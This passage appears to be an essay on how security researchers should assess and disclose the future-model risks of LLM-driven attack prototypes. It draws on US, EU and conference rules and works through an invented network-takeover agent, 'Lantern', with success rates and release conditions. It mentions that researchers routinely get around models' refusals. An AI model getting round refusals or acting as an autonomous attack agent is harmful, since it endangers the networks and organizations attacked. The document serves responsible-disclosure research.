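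US policy on dangerous life-science research covers work that people can "reasonably anticipate" will produce certain dangerous results. The 2024 version explained that experts in the field should expect the result with a non-trivial likelihood, though they needn't be highly confident. They can set aside results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. In May 2025, one day before this version was due to take effect, an executive order told officials to revise or replace it, so it is more useful as a model for wording a likelihood standard than as a settled rule.

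The test would separate two claims about an attack prototype that authors often treat as one. Experts would expect a stronger model to take over more practice networks of the same kind, so an assessment should cover that. It is much less certain that the same agent, using the stronger model, would defeat a bank with an alert security team, so authors could leave that claim out unless they have evidence. Happe and Cito's new item has no such threshold, but the life-science wording could supply one.

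Happe and colleagues also suggest adopting practices from the life sciences. Under their proposal, review boards could evaluate how far a dangerous security model might spread before approving its publication. They also suggest that researchers should test a model capable of sabotaging critical infrastructure only in isolation and not publish it openly. Existing university ethics boards are poorly placed to evaluate such models. Their main concern is the people who take part in research, and USENIX told authors in 2026 not to expect the boards to understand computer security or the norms of the field.

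The third standard is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, although the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A developer that signs the chapter estimates when it will have a model that crosses its next risk threshold. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability, but the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

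AI companies know their own plans and can test a model before anyone else has it. A university group has neither advantage, so it would be unfair to demand the same forecast from both. But both can give a range of dates and state the assumption behind it. This takes one or two sentences, and a reader who rejects the assumption can work out a new range.

### The checklist

Happe and Cito arranged their checklist in three groups. The first, on documentation, combines a titled ethics section with the analysis of affected groups, benefits, harms and misuse that makes up most of the checklist. It includes the item on future models. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) contains worked examples that can help authors analyze affected groups.

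The second group depends on what the researchers did. They should involve an ethics board if their work affects people or other organizations' systems, and warn vendors if they find new flaws. Happe and Cito add that researchers who get around a model's refusals should tell the model's developer. In their audit, nine of the 54 papers reported getting around a model's refusals, and none reported telling the developer.

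The third group has a single item, which is advice on how defenders can protect themselves against the prototype.

An assessment works better if it considers future models under every other item instead of in an extra paragraph at the end. A stronger model may add new groups to the assessment, because unskilled attackers can now use the tool or because organizations that were too much trouble to attack become worthwhile targets. It also changes the success rates used to weigh both benefits and harms. A method of getting around refusals may stop working with the next model or become unnecessary with an open-weight one. Advice to defenders may last longer, but authors should say which parts depend on the agent being slow or clumsy.

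### A specimen

Lantern is an invented prototype whose agent starts with an ordinary employee's login on a practice company network and tries to take over the whole network. The researchers ran it 40 times with a closed model from January 2026 and 40 times with the same company's model from September. They repeated the runs with a plain harness that anyone can download.

| | January model | September model |
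|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 4 of 40 (10%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Plain harness | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 20 points |

The public assessment in a paper finished in December 2026 could read as follows:

> Lantern took over our practice network in 10 percent of runs with the older model and 45 percent with the newer one. With the newer model, it succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than a plain harness, although 40 runs are too few to rule out a difference close to zero or close to 40 points. The network had planted flaws and nobody was defending it, so these rates do not apply to real companies. Misuse is limited today because Lantern often loses track of long attacks and needs a closed model, whose provider can refuse requests or ban users. We expect better models to remove the first limit. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one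 as good as the September model will be available between January and April 2027, which will remove the second. Lantern also needs a login to start from. A better model will not supply one, but criminals can buy stolen ones. We are publishing our results, the practice network and advice for administrators, but will share the code only with vetted researchers. We will stop sharing it, and warn the national cybersecurity agency, if an open-weight model succeeds in 8 of 40 runs. We will release it to everyone if a plain harness comes within 10 points of Lantern on two successive models, because withholding it would then protect almost nobody.

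This is about 230 words, which is longer than the average impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020 but fits easily on the single page that USENIX allowed in 2026.

The researchers withheld the code because, as the table shows, Lantern's contribution doubled between the two models, so the added risk per attempt was still growing and might not have peaked. If the plain harness had scored 43 percent with the September model, the sensible decision would have been to release the code, even though Lantern would have been just as dangerous.

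The specimen also names two results that would reopen the decision. The first would make withholding the code more important, since a leaked copy would work with a model that no provider controls. Eight successes in 40 runs would mean that the true rate is probably above 10 percent, which is enough to be useful to someone who can repeat the attack cheaply. The second would make withholding pointless because attackers would no longer need the code. Groups that write only the first kind of condition may keep code from honest researchers long after that point.

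Measuring the second condition would take more work than the original experiment. At success rates of 70 or 80 percent, the researchers would need roughly 140 runs with each harness to estimate the difference between them to within about 10 percentage points. They could save money by running the comparison only after a new model has clearly improved the plain harness.

### What goes to readers and what goes to reviewers

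Readers need enough to judge the release decision. Reviewers need more, because they have to decide whether the public version is honest.

| Material | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success counts for both models and both harnesses | Everyone | Readers can check the estimate of added risk |
| Limits on misuse, expected dates and conditions for review | Everyone | Administrators can plan, and others can test the forecast |
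| Advice for administrators | Everyone | It helps only if it reaches the people who run networks |
| Why the agent loses track of long attacks, and possible fixes | Reviewers | A programmer could use this to improve the tool |
| Code and complete logs | Reviewers and vetted researchers | Others need them to repeat the runs |

USENIX's 2027 rules allow this division. Authors can give reviewers code they don't intend to publish if they mark it in a separate appendix on open science, where they would also explain why the code is not public. The organizers accept "adversarial risk" as one reason for withholding code, and only the committee members assigned to the paper may see the material.

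At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, authors enter their ethics statement in a field on the submission website, which reviewers can read. Accepted papers must then include an ethics section, so the field isn't a permanent private channel, and a group with sensitive details would do better to ask the organizers first. The symposium's artifact rules support delayed release, but the committee that evaluates code won't assess code that its authors never intend to release. Lantern's researchers could therefore probably have their code evaluated if they set a release date, but not if they only promised to reconsider.

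Keeping material private weakens the science a little, because readers can't repeat the runs with Lantern and have to trust a few anonymous reviewers who may not have time to examine the logs. The symposium publishes a short review with each accepted paper, which could help. The review lists the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns, and the authors can reply. A reviewer who thinks the authors were too relaxed about open-weight models could say so there, where readers would see it.

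### The specimen against the objections

The success rates in the specimen are measurements, and its list of limits comes from the researchers' knowledge of their own tool. Most of it therefore avoids the main objection to such assessments, that security researchers would be guessing. The only dated claim is that an open-weight model will match the September model between January and April 2027, based on the lag that AISI measured. If no such model has appeared by May, readers will know that the claim was wrong and that the assumption about the lag failed.

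The specimen assessment doesn't predict how good the next model will be, because results from two models are too few to extrapolate to a third. In Palisade's tests, two successive GPT models failed every time, and the next succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Lantern's success rate could reach 50 or 95 percent with its next model, and the researchers can't reliably tell which. Their conditions for review help because they depend on what the next model actually does.

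The specimen also doesn't estimate the number of attacks. In the formula N × (p − q) × D, it gives a value for p − q on one practice network but leaves N and D blank, so it doesn't estimate total harm. A group without evidence about criminals is right to leave them blank. The attacks with ARTEX suggest that cheap, compliant models might affect N more than a better success rate would.

The conditions for review also work only if somebody reruns the tests. None of the conference rules for 2026 or 2027 requires authors to return to a prototype after publication, and the doctoral student who built it may have left by then. In 2026, USENIX urged researchers who discover that their past work caused harm to take ownership of it and document it, but that advice applies only once harm has occurred. Others could run the plain harness on Lantern's public practice network, but only people with the code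 could run Lantern itself.

Reruns may also become harder to publish. In 2026 USENIX invited papers that replicate earlier results, but it will not accept them in 2027. A study that reruns several old prototypes with new models might still count as original work, but a rerun of one prototype, as promised in the specimen, probably wouldn't. Conferences could solve much of this with little effort by letting authors attach a dated note to a published paper.

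The other serious objection was that an assessment guides attackers. The sample assessment leaves the most useful guidance, the diagnosis of the agent's failures, out of the public text. It also favors forecasts that defenders can act on and attackers mostly cannot. An administrator who reads that the attack may no longer need a closed model by April 2027 has a reason to finish repairs before then, but a criminal can do little with that date except wait.

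Attackers still get some guidance from the paper. The table of results shows that Lantern's design adds about 20 points with the September model, which gives attackers a reason to copy it, and a competent programmer may guess the main ideas from the paper's description. The researchers could hide the comparison, but then readers couldn't judge the release. Attackers can also learn roughly which model to look out for from the published condition for stopping the release. These risks seem acceptable for a prototype that a plain harness already half matches. They would matter more for a prototype that often succeeded where every public tool failed, and its developers might reasonably give the numbers only to reviewers and government testers.

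The sample assessment also depends on honest authors. A group that wants to release its code could choose a weak version of the plain harness for the first condition or a strong one for the second, or set a threshold that no model will reach for years. Reviewers with the code and logs can catch some of this. They could also ask the group to specify the plain harness and its settings before running the tests, which takes little effort.
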